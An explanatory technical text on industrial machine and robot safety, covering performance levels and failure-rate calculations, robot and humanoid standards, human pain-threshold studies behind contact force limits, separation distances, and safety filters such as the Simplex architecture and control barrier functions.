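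The standards use two main scales. ISO 13849-1 uses performance levels (PL), from a to e. The International Electrotechnical Commission's general standard, IEC 61508, and its version for machinery, IEC 62061, use safety integrity levels (SIL). In *Machine Safety*, Lundteigen (2026) explains both methods and notes that machine builders may choose between them.

### Choosing the level for a robot's stop

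Suppose a robot arm works behind a fence and has to stop when someone opens the gate. The designer first decides which performance level the stop needs by answering three questions about what could happen without it. Hauke, Schaefer and colleagues (2019) explain the criteria in *Functional safety of machine controls*.

The first question is how serious the injury could be. A fast industrial arm can kill, so the injury is rated "serious", which covers death and injuries that do not normally heal. The second question is how often people are exposed. Exposure counts as frequent if people enter more than once every 15 minutes or spend more than a twentieth of the machine's operating time in danger. A worker who goes in for ten minutes each shift to clear a jam falls below both limits. The last question is whether the person could get out of the way, which is scarcely possible with an arm at full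 speed.

| Injury | Exposure | Avoidance possible | Avoidance scarcely possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slight | Seldom or short | PL a | PL b |
| Slight | Frequent or long | PL b | PL c |
| Serious | Seldom or short | PL c | PL d |
| Serious | Frequent or long | PL d | PL e |

The stop therefore needs PL d. If the arm moved slowly enough for the worker to step aside, PL c would be enough. Under this method, human alertness lowers the required level by only one step.

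These answers are judgements, and the same engineer can give different ones. Lundteigen assesses the guard door of a circular saw under two standards. For ISO 13849-1, she describes the blade as clearly visible, with enough room to get away, and arrives at PL d. For IEC 62061, she rates escape as only rarely possible and arrives at SIL 2, which is equivalent to PL d. If she had rated escape the same way for ISO 13849-1, the result would have been PL e.

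Designers may lower the required level by one if a hazardous event is improbable, for instance because similar machines have had few accidents. Hauke and colleagues add that the new machine's level must not fall below that of the machines used for comparison. Those machines may have had few accidents because of their safeguards, so their record cannot justify weaker ones.

### From part lifetimes to a failure rate

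A dangerous failure is one that stops the safety function from working. For example, a relay that sticks closed has failed dangerously because the motor keeps its power. If the relay sticks open instead, the robot stops for no reason, which is annoying but safe.

The parts that carry out the function form a channel. In the simplest design for the robot, a gate switch signals a controller, which opens a relay called a contactor and cuts power to the motors. All three have to work, so their failure rates add up. Suppose the mean time to dangerous failure is 150 years for the switch, 100 for the controller and 60 for the contactor:

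1/150 + 1/100 + 1/60 = 1/30

The channel as a whole has a mean time to dangerous failure of 30 years. A year has 8,760 hours, so the rate is 1/(30 × 8,760), or about 3.8 × 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour. The two scales compare as follows:

| Dangerous failures per hour | Performance level | SIL |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | a | none |
| 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | b | 1 |
| 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | c | 1 |
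| 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | d | 2 |
| 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | e | 3 |

The single channel only reaches PL b, two levels short. (A simplified table that Lundteigen reproduces would give it PL c, because that table treats all channels between 30 and 100 years alike.)

The calculation assumes a constant failure rate, so about half of all channels with a mean of 30 years would fail within 20 years.

For parts that wear, the figure also depends on how often people use them. Manufacturers state the number of operations by which 10% of the parts have failed dangerously, and the designer divides this by a tenth of the yearly operations to get the mean time to dangerous failure. In Lundteigen's saw, the number is 20 million operations for the door switch and 2 million for the contactor. The channel's mean time to dangerous failure is about 49,800 years if the operator opens the door once a day, but 52 years if the operator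 opens it every minute for 16 hours a day. The calculation is therefore only valid for the pattern of use the designer assumed.

Better parts alone would not be enough for the robot. For a single channel without automatic checks, the standard's table stops at a mean time to dangerous failure of 100 years, where the rate is 1.14 × 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour. That is still PL c, so the designer has to change the arrangement of the parts.

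### Adding a second, monitored channel

ISO 13849-1 defines five arrangements, called categories. Categories B and 1 have one channel, and Category 1 must use well-tried components. Category 2 adds periodic automatic tests. Category 3 has two channels, so one fault does not disable the function, and its automatic checks detect some faults. Category 4 also has two channels but must detect nearly all faults, including ones that accumulate.

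Diagnostic coverage is the share of dangerous failures that the automatic checks detect. In a robot cell, for example, a controller can compare two gate switches whenever the gate opens. If one reads "open" and the other "closed", the controller keeps the robot stopped until someone repairs the fault. The same comparison would detect a wire that a mechanic forgot to remove from across one switch's contact.

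Omron's *PFHD and PL* reproduces the results table from the 2015 edition of the standard. For channels with a mean time to dangerous failure of 30 years, it gives these rates, which the last column converts into years:

| Arrangement | Diagnostic coverage | Dangerous failures per hour | Level | Average time between failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One channel (Category 1) | None | 3.80 × 10⁻⁶ | b | 30 years |
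| One tested channel (Category 2) | 60% | 2.06 × 10⁻⁶ | c | 55 years |
| One tested channel (Category 2) | 90% | 1.21 × 10⁻⁶ | c | 94 years |
| Two channels (Category 3) | 60% | 6.94 × 10⁻⁷ | d | 164 years |
| Two channels (Category 3) | 90% | 2.65 × 10⁻⁷ | d | 431 years |
| Two channels (Category 4) | 99% | 9.54 × 10⁻⁸ | e | 1,197 years |

A second channel with modest monitoring is enough to bring the stop into PL d. In a fleet of 1,000 robots, about six would lose the stop function each year, compared with 33 if each had a single channel.

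Monitoring matters because a second channel can hide a failure in the first. The robot still stops when the gate opens, so nobody notices that it has lost its backup. With 60% coverage, each channel has an undetected failure about once in 75 years, and the chance of at least one over 20 years is about 23%. With 90% coverage, that chance falls to about 6%.

The table assumes a service life of 20 years and that 2% of each channel's failures have a common cause that disables both channels. At 99% coverage, these shared failures account for most of the remaining failure rate (0.02 × 3.8 × 10⁻⁶ = 7.6 × 10⁻⁸), so better monitoring would hardly lower it. ISO's *Safety of machinery — Safety-related parts of control systems* (2026) gives equations for other service lives and common-cause shares, and these closely reproduce the table in the current 2023 edition.

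Even a rough comparison of these rates with human performance shows that a person would be a poor replacement for the gate switch. If the gate opens once every eight hours and someone repairs the stop as soon as it fails to work, the single-channel stop would fail on about one opening in 33,000, and the two-channel stop with 60% coverage on about one in 180,000. In the vigilance experiments, observers missed between 15% and 50% of signals. The comparison is rough because watching for a rare signal on a screen is a different task from watching a gate, and because the calculated rates leave out design mistakes.

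The standard limits how far a design may rely on people to respond. Hauke and colleagues explain that when a Category 2 system finds a fault, it may sometimes give a warning instead of bringing the machine to a safe state, but only where the required level is PL c or lower. For the robot's PL d stop, a Category 2 system would have to bring the robot to a safe state automatically.

Machines with these ratings still need maintenance. Lundteigen suggests renewing the parts of a frequently used safety function about every ten years, or sooner if the manufacturer says so, because the assumed failure rates do not hold for worn-out parts.

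### What the SIL standards do differently

A function with a dangerous failure rate between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁶ per hour falls within both PL d and SIL 2. The main practical difference between the standards is that IEC 62061 lets designers assemble a function from separately assessed parts, without fitting the whole function into one of five categories.

Lundteigen shows this by adding a second contactor to the saw while keeping a single door switch. None of the ISO categories fits this arrangement. Under IEC 62061, she adds 8.0 × 10⁻⁸ for the switch to 5.2 × 10⁻⁸ for the pair of contactors and gets 1.3 × 10⁻⁷, which is within SIL 2. According to ISO's 2026 report, the two standards' methods usually give somewhat different rates for the same design, so there is some reason to doubt a result close to a boundary.

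IEC 61508 also has a SIL 4, for dangerous failure rates below 10⁻⁸ per hour, but IEC 62061 does not allow it. Lundteigen thinks the likely reason is that people interact with machines too much. A rate of 10⁻⁸ per hour is one dangerous failure in about 11,400 years. That figure would be meaningful only if human mistakes in design, operation or maintenance were even rarer.

### Why software is outside the calculation

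Like fault tree arithmetic, the calculation covers only random failures, not systematic failures, which come from mistakes in specification, design or software. The rate at which a programming mistake causes failures depends on how often the conditions that trigger it occur. Engineers usually do not know that frequency, because if they had identified the conditions, they would have corrected the mistake. A second channel running the same program does not help, since both channels will fail in the same way at the same moment.

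ISO 13849-1 and IEC 62061 therefore deal with systematic failures by regulating how people develop the system. IEC 62061 has rules for each stage of software development, from writing requirements and choosing programming tools to testing, documentation and managing later changes. Users must not be able to modify the safety software. Designers can also build the two channels differently so that one mistake is less likely to affect both, as in a paper-cutting guillotine that Hauke and colleagues describe.

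A design cannot qualify for PL d on its failure rate alone, because the level also requires measures to prevent software mistakes. These measures do not enter the calculation, so the robot's failure rate of 6.94 × 10⁻⁷ would be the same whether its software was excellent or had a serious mistake. The grade combines a calculated rate for the hardware with a judgement that careful development has made software mistakes unlikely. A proof of the code, as on Line 14 of the Paris Métro, is more direct evidence about the software, although it still depends on the specification.

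### The 2025 standard for industrial robots

ISO 13849-1 explains how to grade a safety function but not which functions a robot should have. ISO 10218 specifies those functions, and ISO revised it in 2025 for the first time since 2011. Part 1, ISO's *Robotics* (2025), covers the robot itself. Part 2, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), covers the complete application, including the tool, the workpiece and the surrounding cell.

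*Warning! Explicit Content* (Nelson Shea, 2025) reports that Part 1 now requires more than 20 safety functions, up from just a few in 2011. Nelson Shea works for the robot maker Universal Robots and has chaired the ISO group responsible for robot safety. The functions include emergency and protective stops, monitoring of speed limits, and limits on stopping time and distance. A performance level does not cover stopping time or distance, so a stop that works every time can still be too slow to protect a worker who reaches the arm before it halts.

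Nelson Shea says the biggest change is that the revision makes explicit what careful readers could already infer. She knows of no problem caused by the earlier lack of one new requirement, on lifting strength. But she also says that every robot manufacturer has gaps to fill in its safety functions, so the revision does more than clarify the text.

The new edition divides robots into Class I and Class II, with different requirements for their safety functions. It includes a test of the maximum force a Class I robot can exert, which suggests that this class is for weaker arms whose failures do less harm. It also adds cybersecurity requirements. Failure-rate calculations assume that faults occur at random, so they don't account for an intruder who deliberately raises a robot's speed limit.

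The standard no longer uses the term "collaborative robot". Only an application can count as collaborative, meaning that people can safely share the space with the robot while it works. This is because a light arm that is safe around people while carrying a foam block can be dangerous when it carries a knife. ISO therefore moved most of its earlier guidance on collaboration into Part 2, including the force and distance limits that protect people nearby.

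Whoever gives a certified arm a tool and a task therefore still has to assess the combination. Mantis Robotics (2026) announced that its MR-1 arm had 47 safety functions certified to PL d and could work at high speed without a fence. The company lists certification to ISO 10218-1 and ISO 13849-1, which cover the arm and its control system. The number of functions does not measure safety, since a robot needs only the ones that address its hazards.

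European countries must withdraw conflicting national standards by March 2027. Both parts of ISO 10218 apply only to workplaces that exclude the public, where everyone near the robot is a working adult. They do not cover a robot that serves customers in a restaurant, however reliable its stop function is.

### Robots that fall when the power goes off

The discussion so far has relied on the fact that removing power makes a fixed robot arm safe. A robot that balances on two legs, however, needs power to stay upright. Mint's *The quest to make humanoid robots safe enough for humans* reports that some humanoids now weigh nearly 200 pounds (about 90 kg), and a safety engineer in the article warns that one could fall and crush someone. Manufacturers told the newspaper they knew of no deaths or serious injuries.

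This undermines the failure-rate calculation as well as the emergency stop. Diagnostic coverage improves a rating because the machine can go to a safe state as soon as it detects a fault. A humanoid that detects a dead knee motor but falls anyway gains little from the detection. Lundteigen explains that if a machine cannot reach a safe state, and nobody can repair the fault before the function is next needed, the designer must count detected failures along with undetected ones. With 90% coverage, counting both multiplies the failure rate for each channel by ten.

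Balancing then becomes a safety function, and a far more complicated one than cutting the power, because sensors, software and several motors must keep working together. One alternative is to make the fall less harmful. Neura Robotics told Mint that its 176-pound humanoid tries to regain its balance after a fault and, if that fails, collapses onto itself. Another is to keep people away, which makes a fall an acceptable safe state again. At one car-parts factory, humanoids from Agility work inside a Plexiglas cage.

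ISO is developing a standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots that must actively keep their balance. It will cover two-legged and four-legged robots, and wheeled ones that would topple without power. ZDNet Korea reports that the project was approved in May 2025 and involves more than 120 experts from 17 countries, with publication planned for around May 2028. Until then, manufacturers have no agreed way to show that a balancing robot is safe around workers.

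China has moved faster on national standards. Beijing Daily's *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比* (2026) describes six standards for humanoid robots that take effect in April 2027, with a suggested top speed of 0.5 metres per second near people. Most of the figures it reports concern performance, such as gripping a rigid object successfully at least 90% of the time. If a safety function were needed once an hour and failed one time in ten, it would not meet even PL a, the lowest performance level.

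### Safety functions that a machine has learned

A neural network that detects people could replace the gate switch and let the robot work without a fence. If a person approached once an hour, PL d would require the whole function to fail on fewer than one approach in a million. The network's misses would be systematic failures, because the same image produces the same wrong answer every time. The development rules depend on engineers being able to check the code against written requirements, which is rarely possible for such a network.

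A 2024 technical report from ISO and IEC, TR 5469, sorts AI technology into three classes: technology that existing safety standards can cover, technology that needs additional methods, and technology that no known methods can make acceptable. The report offers guidance but sets no requirements. A planned technical specification, TS 22440, is meant to set them.

The EU's Machinery Regulation, adopted in 2023, will apply to some of these systems regardless when it replaces the existing directive on 20 January 2027. Certifico's *Essential Health and Safety Requirements* reproduces the regulation's rules for control systems with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic". Such a system must not make the machine act beyond its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct the machine at all times. If software performs a safety function, the machine must be able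 to record data on safety-related decisions, and the data must be kept for a year.

For all machines, the manufacturer must establish the limits of the safety functions during risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning. A manufacturer can meet much of this requirement by having the learned controller plan the movements and a conventional safety-rated limiter enforce the limits. That is harder when the network itself has to recognise the danger. The regulation also requires a notified body to assess learned components that perform safety functions, so manufacturers cannot certify these components themselves. It is less clear whether "self-evolving" covers a network that stopped learning before it left the factory.

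Under the regulation, manufacturers have little scope to compensate for a weak safety function with a human monitor. Emergency stops, which usually depend on someone noticing the danger, may back up other safeguards but not replace them. The regulation's ergonomics rules also call for designers to avoid "monitoring that requires lengthy concentration".

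## Measurements on people that set the limits for robots

A safety-rated speed limit can work every time and still let a robot hurt someone if the limit is too high. For a robot that shares a space with people, engineers can set a minimum distance, so that the robot stops before it reaches anyone, or a maximum force, so that it can touch people but not hit them hard. The minimum distance depends on how fast people walk, and the maximum force depends on how much their bodies can withstand.

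Both methods appear in ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification that ISO published in 2016 and absorbed into ISO 10218-2 in 2025.

### Pressing on people until it hurts

Many of the contact limits come from a study that researchers at the University of Mainz finished in 2014 for DGUV, the umbrella body of Germany's workplace accident insurers. DGUV's *Experimental assessment of pain thresholds in major parts of the human body* gives the main results. The researchers tested 100 healthy adults aged 18 to 66, including 57 men and 40 metalworkers, at 29 points on the body.

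DGUV's *Human mechanical strain limits (pain thresholds)* (2015) describes how researchers measured the point at which pressure becomes painful. They fixed the body part in position, and a machine pressed a small square plunger with rounded edges against it, steadily increasing the force. The person pushed a button when the pressure began to hurt. The researchers measured each point on the body three times and recorded the total force and the highest pressure under the plunger.

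Pain thresholds varied widely between people. At the pad of the index finger, the median was 58 newtons (roughly the weight of 6 kg), but a tenth of the subjects felt pain by 35 N and another tenth only above 102 N. At the chewing muscle, the median was 15 N. Men and metalworkers tolerated more force than other subjects, while age made little difference.

ISO/TS 15066 sets its pressure limits at the 75th percentile of the recorded pain thresholds, so three-quarters of the subjects reported pain at or below the limit. A robot that stays within the limit can therefore still hurt most people slightly.

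The limits on total force have a weaker basis. The limit for the face is 65 N, yet 90% of the Mainz subjects felt pain at the chewing muscle by 26 N, so the limit can't have come directly from those measurements. A broad surface hurts less than a small plunger at the same force, which may justify a higher limit. But the committee had to estimate that limit from older literature. According to Fraunhofer IFF (2019), a German institute for factory automation, most of the specification's limits were provisional because no complete set of verified values existed.

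These limits apply to sustained pressure. For impacts shorter than half a second, the specification doubles them, except at the skull, forehead and face.

### From a force to a speed

A robot's contact force has to be limited before it hits anyone, so engineers convert the permitted force into a speed. *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli, 2026) sets out the derivation, which treats the robot and the body part as two masses, m_R and m_H, with a spring of stiffness k between them to represent the flesh.

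The robot arrives at speed v and the body part is at rest. The spring compresses until both masses move at the same speed, which is when the force peaks. Conservation of momentum gives that common speed as m_R v/(m_R + m_H). By then the moving masses have lost kinetic energy equal to ½μv², where:

μ = m_R m_H/(m_R + m_H)

The spring now holds that energy. A spring under force F stores F²/2k, so setting the two amounts equal gives the permitted speed:

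v = F/√(μk)

The robot's effective mass, m_R, is half the mass of its moving parts plus its load. An arm with 20 kg of moving parts that carries 5 kg therefore counts as 15 kg. Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi (2023), in *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066*, reproduce the specification's values for the body, which give these results for such an arm:

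| | Hand | Chest |
|---|---|---|
| Force limit, sustained contact | 140 N | 140 N |
| Stiffness, k | 75 N/mm | 25 N/mm |
| Effective mass of body part, m_H | 0.6 kg | 40 kg |
| Combined mass, μ | 0.58 kg | 10.9 kg |
| Permitted speed at 140 N | 0.67 m/s | 0.27 m/s |
| Permitted speed at 280 N (brief impact) | 1.35 m/s | 0.54 m/s |
| Permitted speed at 140 N if the body part is trapped | 0.13 m/s | 0.23 m/s |

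The robot may approach a free hand two and a half times as fast as it may approach a chest, although the force limit is the same. The hand is three times as stiff, which by itself would reduce the permitted speed by a factor of 1.7. But the hand weighs little and the robot easily knocks it aside, whereas the chest has much of the body behind it, so μ is 19 times smaller for the hand. This raises the permitted speed by a factor of 4.3.

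A hand resting against a table cannot move aside, so m_H is treated as infinite and μ rises to the robot's full 15 kg. The robot's permitted speed for contact with the hand drops to a fifth of its former value, while the limit for the chest barely changes, so the robot must now move more slowly for the hand than for the chest. Zanella and colleagues point out that the specification lowers the force limit for trapped body parts but doesn't change the masses in the formula. They conclude that the specification may underestimate the risk, particularly for the neck, arms and hands.

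The formula also applies to relative speed, so a person who walks into a stationary robot at 1.6 m/s exceeds every speed in the table, and no limit on the robot can prevent that.

### Checking the formula against real robots

Kirschner, Mansfeld and colleagues (2022), in *ISO/TS 15066*, compared the formula with measurements from four commercial robots. The robots struck a device simulating a hand or a back with no room to recoil. For the hand, the measured force sometimes exceeded the prediction by more than 100 N, which is a large error when the impact limit is 280 N. For the back, the formula mostly overestimated the force, often by more than 100 N, so using it would have slowed the robots unnecessarily.

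One likely reason is that the formula treats the robot as a coasting mass. Real motors keep pushing until the controller detects the contact and stops them, and Kirschner and colleagues argue that a better model would have to include the robot's sensitivity and braking distance. The effective mass also changes with the arm's posture. For one arm, the specification's rule gave 5.5 kg, while a calculation based on its actual posture gave 2.9 kg. Zanella and colleagues note that the rule can also underestimate the mass and so permit too high a speed.

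Engineers can measure the force instead, but this takes time. Kirschner and colleagues needed about 50 minutes to find an acceptable speed for one position and one body part. Three positions and two body parts would take more than five hours, and even a minor change to the robot's task can mean repeating the work. The readings also need correcting, because the spring in the measuring device does not always match the stiffness of the body part. DGUV publishes a conversion table for this.

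Neither the formula nor the force limits cover sharp objects. A force of 140 N acting through a tool tip of 0.1 cm² produces an average pressure of 1,400 N/cm². The median pain threshold measured at Mainz for the finger pad was a peak pressure of 185 N/cm². The specification calls for designers to avoid sharp contact altogether. This is sensible, but it rules out many useful tools unless something else keeps people away.

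### Stopping before contact

If contact would be too dangerous, the robot has to stop before a person arrives. A scanner measures the distance to the nearest person, and the controller brakes when that distance falls below:

S = v_H(T_r + T_s) + v_R T_r + B + allowances

Here v_H is the person's speed and v_R the robot's, T_r is the time the system takes to react, T_s is the time the robot takes to stop, and B is its braking distance. Suppose the person walks at 1.6 m/s towards a robot that is moving at 1 m/s, and the robot reacts in 0.1 seconds and then brakes steadily for 0.3 seconds:

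- the person covers 1.6 × 0.4 = 0.64 m;
- the robot covers 1 × 0.1 = 0.10 m before it brakes;
- it covers another ½ × 1 × 0.3 = 0.15 m while braking.

The total is 0.89 m, and the person's movement accounts for nearly three-quarters of it. Slowing the robot therefore helps mainly by shortening its stopping time.

The allowances can be as large as the rest of the distance. A scanner near the floor detects legs, but a person's arm may reach well ahead of them. The 2010 edition of ISO 13855 adds at least 0.85 m for this, which would bring the distance to 1.74 m. Designers must also add the possible error in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

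The walking speed also comes from ISO 13855. *Virtual Adversarial Humans finding Hazards in Robot Workplaces* (2021) explains that this standard governs devices such as laser scanners and light curtains. The 2010 edition justifies its assumed speeds by practical experience, so the figure of 1.6 m/s (5.8 km/h), a brisk walk, is closer to a convention than to a measured limit like the pain thresholds. The standard does not cover people who run, jump or fall.

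If someone jogs at 3 m/s towards the robot in the example, and the robot starts to react at 0.89 m, they meet about 0.23 seconds later, with the robot still moving at 0.57 m/s. A factory can reasonably forbid running, but the distance limit then depends on people obeying the rule.

### Pain, injury and later collision tests

Pain is a convenient threshold because researchers can measure it without injuring anyone. Zanella and colleagues explain that data on injuries come mostly from corpses, crash dummies and reconstructed accidents, which provide little information about bruises and other mild harm. They regard pain as a cautious substitute for injury because it normally begins at a lower pressure.

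The experiments largely support this. The Mainz researchers recorded 16 small bruises in 12,047 measurements, and limited evidence from other studies suggests that bruising or swelling starts at about three times the force that first causes pain. This margin is the main argument for raising the limits. *Fraunhofer IFF Robots Punch People for Research* (Demaitre, 2016) reported the objection that the onset of pain was too restrictive a threshold. The counterargument is that workers may be hit repeatedly, and few would accept a machine that regularly hurts them, even if it leaves no mark.

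Fraunhofer also tested the specification's limits for impacts, which had the least evidence behind them. Fraunhofer IFF (2021) describes studies of more than 100 people between 2015 and 2019. The researchers swung a padded or hard-edged pendulum at each person, a little faster each time, until the blow hurt slightly. Subjects wore sleep masks and headphones so they would not tense their muscles in anticipation. Doctors ruled out hitting the neck muscle, so the researchers estimated its limits.

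The results roughly confirmed the limit for hands but not the one for the chest. The specification allows 280 N for a blunt impact on either the hand or the breastbone. Fraunhofer's data gave limits of 250 to 390 N at different points on the hand, but only 110 N at the breastbone. Using that lower limit would reduce the speed at which the 15 kg robot in the example could approach a chest from 0.54 to 0.21 m/s. Doubling the sustained limit was also a crude rule, because the actual ratio for blunt contact ranged from 1.1 to 2.7.

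The pressure limits are also in dispute. Fraunhofer repeated the Mainz procedure with an identical plunger on 11 people and obtained much lower pressures at most points. At the chewing muscle, the 90th percentile was 51 N/cm², compared with 182 N/cm² at Mainz. Eleven people are too few to settle the dispute, and both teams had to estimate the pressure at the plunger's edges, where the sensor had gaps. But such a large difference is probably due more to the measuring method than to the people, which is a reason to be careful with any limit that depends on peak pressure.

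None of this has changed the official limits. Zanella and colleagues report that ISO 10218-2 adopted the 2016 limits from ISO/TS 15066 unchanged in 2025, although that specification had described them as open to revision. Nelson Shea expects ISO/TS 15066 to become a separate standard eventually, which would give the committee another chance to revise them.

### The cost in speed

If a robot can't detect which part of the body it might hit, its speed must be limited for the worst case. Zanella and colleagues calculated that a light research arm may move at about 2.2 m/s on average if it can hit only a hand that is free to move. If it might hit a face and trap it against something, the limit is about 0.1 m/s, so moving a part one metre would take ten seconds. Many factory tasks would not be worth automating at that speed.

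Zanella and colleagues recommend sensors that recognise which body part is near and whether it could become trapped. They estimate that a robot arm with this information could often move more than ten times as fast. But the recognition would then be a safety function, and it would have to be as reliable as the limiter it relaxes. If a neural network mistook a face for a forearm, it would let the robot move too fast near the face.

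Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi instead suggest a controller that makes the arm respond to a push as if it were lighter, which lowers m_R in the formula and so raises the permitted speed. It worked in simulation, but it protects people only while the software works.

### Homes and humanoids

The measurements apply better to factories than to homes. The Mainz subjects were working-age adults, and Fraunhofer recruited only people aged 16 to 67. DGUV warns that the Mainz results do not readily apply to people who are ill. A household robot may come into contact with toddlers, or with elderly people who have fragile bones and thin skin.

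Adjusting the formula for a child's body mass would make it even less protective. If a child's chest had an effective mass of 10 kg instead of 40 kg, the permitted speed for the 15 kg robot would rise from 0.27 to 0.36 m/s, because a lighter body is easier to push away. A lower force limit could correct this, but researchers would struggle to justify hurting children in experiments to find one.

Humanoids can also fall on people. Sárosi (2025), in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, reviewed 121 studies and found that safety standards lagged behind the technology. As a rough calculation, suppose a 90 kg humanoid, 1.7 m tall, topples like a rigid pole onto the head of someone sitting down, one metre above the floor. Its top would hit at about 4.5 m/s with an effective mass of 30 kg. The specification's contact limits for the skull permit 0.17 m/s.

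A real humanoid might reduce the speed by bending its knees or putting out an arm, but it would need to reduce it by a factor of more than 25. Keeping people at a distance is more realistic. The distance must then cover the fall as well as the stop, which adds as much as 1.7 m to the 0.89 m in the earlier example and leaves little usable space in an ordinary kitchen.

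## Experiments with automatic limits on unverified controllers and AI agents

A robot that always moves slowly enough for the worst case may be too slow to be useful. A safety filter instead lets the robot move freely and intervenes only when a command would be dangerous. The filter is a small trusted program between an unverified decision-maker and the motors or software tools that carry out its decisions. It passes on, changes or blocks each command.

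Engineers then have to verify only the filter and its fallback, so the decision-maker can be a huge neural network, a buggy program or a person. But the filter needs accurate information, enough time to act, and a safe action to replace the command it blocks.

### A simple controller in reserve

The best-known design is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha of the University of Illinois described in a 2001 paper, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. Crenshaw (2008), in a doctoral thesis from the same university, says it combines two algorithms so that a system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other.

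*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the idea with a sorting program. Suppose engineers have proved a slow sorting program correct but cannot verify a much faster one. They run the fast program first, but it can access the list only through a verified component that can rearrange items but not add, delete or alter them. A quick check then tests whether the items are in order. If they aren't, or if the fast program takes too long, the slow program sorts the list instead. The result is always correct, however bad the fast program is. Sha points out that even a person could do the fast sorting under the same guarantee.

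Commands to a machine are harder to check, because there may be no way to tell whether a steering command is correct. Sha's solution is to check only whether the simple backup controller could still recover from the state the command leads to. The filter rejects any command that might make recovery impossible and accepts all others without establishing that they are correct.

Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777. Its normal flight controller is complex and performs well over a wide range of conditions. Its secondary controller is based on control laws from the Boeing 747, which had been in use for more than 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the conditions the secondary controller can handle.

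The unverified component can also be a person. After major surgery, some patients can press a button to get more morphine from an infusion pump. They may press it when another dose would be dangerous, so the pump has to be safe whatever they do. This is the reverse of human monitoring, because the machine guards against human mistakes.

Sha lists three properties engineers must verify. Faults in the complex component must not corrupt the simple one or the software that switches between them. The simple component must run on time. It must also work correctly despite every fault the design allows for.

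### A cart in front of a wall

Suppose a cart is rolling at 2 metres per second towards a wall 1.5 metres away. It can brake at 2 m/s², and a filter checks the commands from its learned controller every 0.1 seconds. The controller outputs a command to accelerate at 4 m/s².

Braking from 2 metres per second takes 2²/(2 × 2) = 1 metre, so the cart has half a metre to spare. If the filter let the command through, the cart would travel 0.22 metres before the next check and reach 2.4 metres per second. It would then need 1.44 metres to stop but have only 1.28. Even with full braking, it would hit the wall at 0.8 metres per second.

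The filter therefore calculates the largest acceleration, a, that leaves enough room to brake at the next check:

(2 + 0.1a)²/(2 × 2) ≤ 1.5 − (0.2 + 0.005a)

The left side is the braking distance after 0.1 seconds, and the right side is the distance to the wall at that moment. The inequality is Platzer and Quesel's condition for trains, solved for the acceleration. It holds for a up to about 2.7 m/s², so the filter reduces the command from 4 m/s² to 2.7 m/s². At the next check the cart has no spare distance, and the filter applies the brakes.

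If the sensor is wrong and the wall is really 1 metre away, the filter still allows 2.7 m/s². At the next check, the cart needs 1.29 metres to stop and has only 0.79, so it hits the wall at about 1.4 metres per second. With the correct distance, the filter would have braked at once and the cart would have stopped just in time.

The filter's calculations were correct, so a proof of its code would not have prevented the collision. A half-metre margin for sensor error, like the one for trains, would let the cart stop safely in this example, but the cart would also brake half a metre early whenever the sensor was right.

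Fixed margins are less suitable for errors that vary with conditions, such as those of a sonar in murky water. Ruchkin and colleagues suggest that a system could switch to a safer mode when its confidence in an assumption drops, without waiting for a definite fault, but they leave this to future research. Such a switch might help if the cart's distance readings became erratic, but a sensor that was consistently wrong might go undetected.

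### Barrier functions and robots that strangers program

Control barrier functions extend this reasoning to machines with more complicated motion. The designer chooses a function h of the machine's state that is zero or positive wherever the machine is safe. The filter then allows only commands that satisfy:

rate of change of h ≥ −γh

Here γ is a positive number that sets how cautious the filter is. As h approaches zero, the rate at which it may fall also approaches zero, so h never becomes negative. A robotics project summary, *CPS TTP Option Synergy Safe and Secure Open Access Multi Robot Systems*, gives a more general version of this condition. If a command breaks the condition, the filter changes the command just enough to satisfy it.

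For the cart, h can be the distance to the wall minus the braking distance, so h starts at 0.5 metres. An acceleration of a makes h fall at 2 + a metres per second, so the condition becomes 2 + a ≤ 0.5γ. With γ = 5, the cart may accelerate at up to 0.5 m/s². With γ = 10, it may accelerate at up to 3 m/s², which is above the safe limit of 2.7 m/s². The formula assumes the filter checks continuously. With 0.1 seconds between checks, a cart accelerating at 3 m/s² would need about 4 centimetres more room to stop than it has. The designer therefore has to take the checking interval into account when choosing γ.

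The Robotarium is a laboratory where outsiders can upload programs over the internet and run them on a group of small wheeled robots. Pickem, Wang and colleagues (2016) explain in *Safe, Remote-Access Swarm Robotics Research on the Robotarium* that they chose barrier functions because they had to build in safety at the design stage without overly restricting what users could run. *The Robotarium* (2016) describes a user's program that treated each robot as a point and had no collision avoidance. The robots could run it successfully only because the laboratory's software, including the barrier-function filter, adapted its commands.

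A later paper, also called *The Robotarium*, reports on a year of autonomous operation. Users submitted 3,402 experiments, of which 0.76% (about 26) failed and needed human intervention to recover. People therefore had to intervene about once every two weeks, for recovery rather than monitoring. This is a good result for programs written by outsiders, but it does not measure how well the filter prevents collisions, because experiments can fail for many other reasons and the laboratory had also introduced new robots and software.

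### Taking control of a drone in time

A trial with a simulated drone shows more clearly how a filter can fail. *SOTER* (2018) presents a programming framework based on the Simplex design. In the trial, the untrusted controller was the drone's standard autopilot software, which sometimes caused collisions. The researchers used a design tool to generate a more cautious safe controller that was guaranteed to avoid obstacles.

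At regular intervals, a decision module calculates whether the drone could hit something within the next two intervals under the worst possible commands. If so, the safe controller takes over. Otherwise, the drone will still be at least one interval from any collision at the next check. Once the drone is well clear of obstacles, the autopilot takes control again. On one test course, the drone took an average of 10 seconds with the autopilot alone, 24 seconds with the safe controller alone, and 14 seconds with both.

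The same method can protect the battery. The drone must land if two more intervals at maximum power use would leave too little charge to land from its greatest height. The safe state depends on the hazard, so when walls are the danger, a later version, *SOTER on ROS* (2020), steers the drone back to the middle of its workspace.

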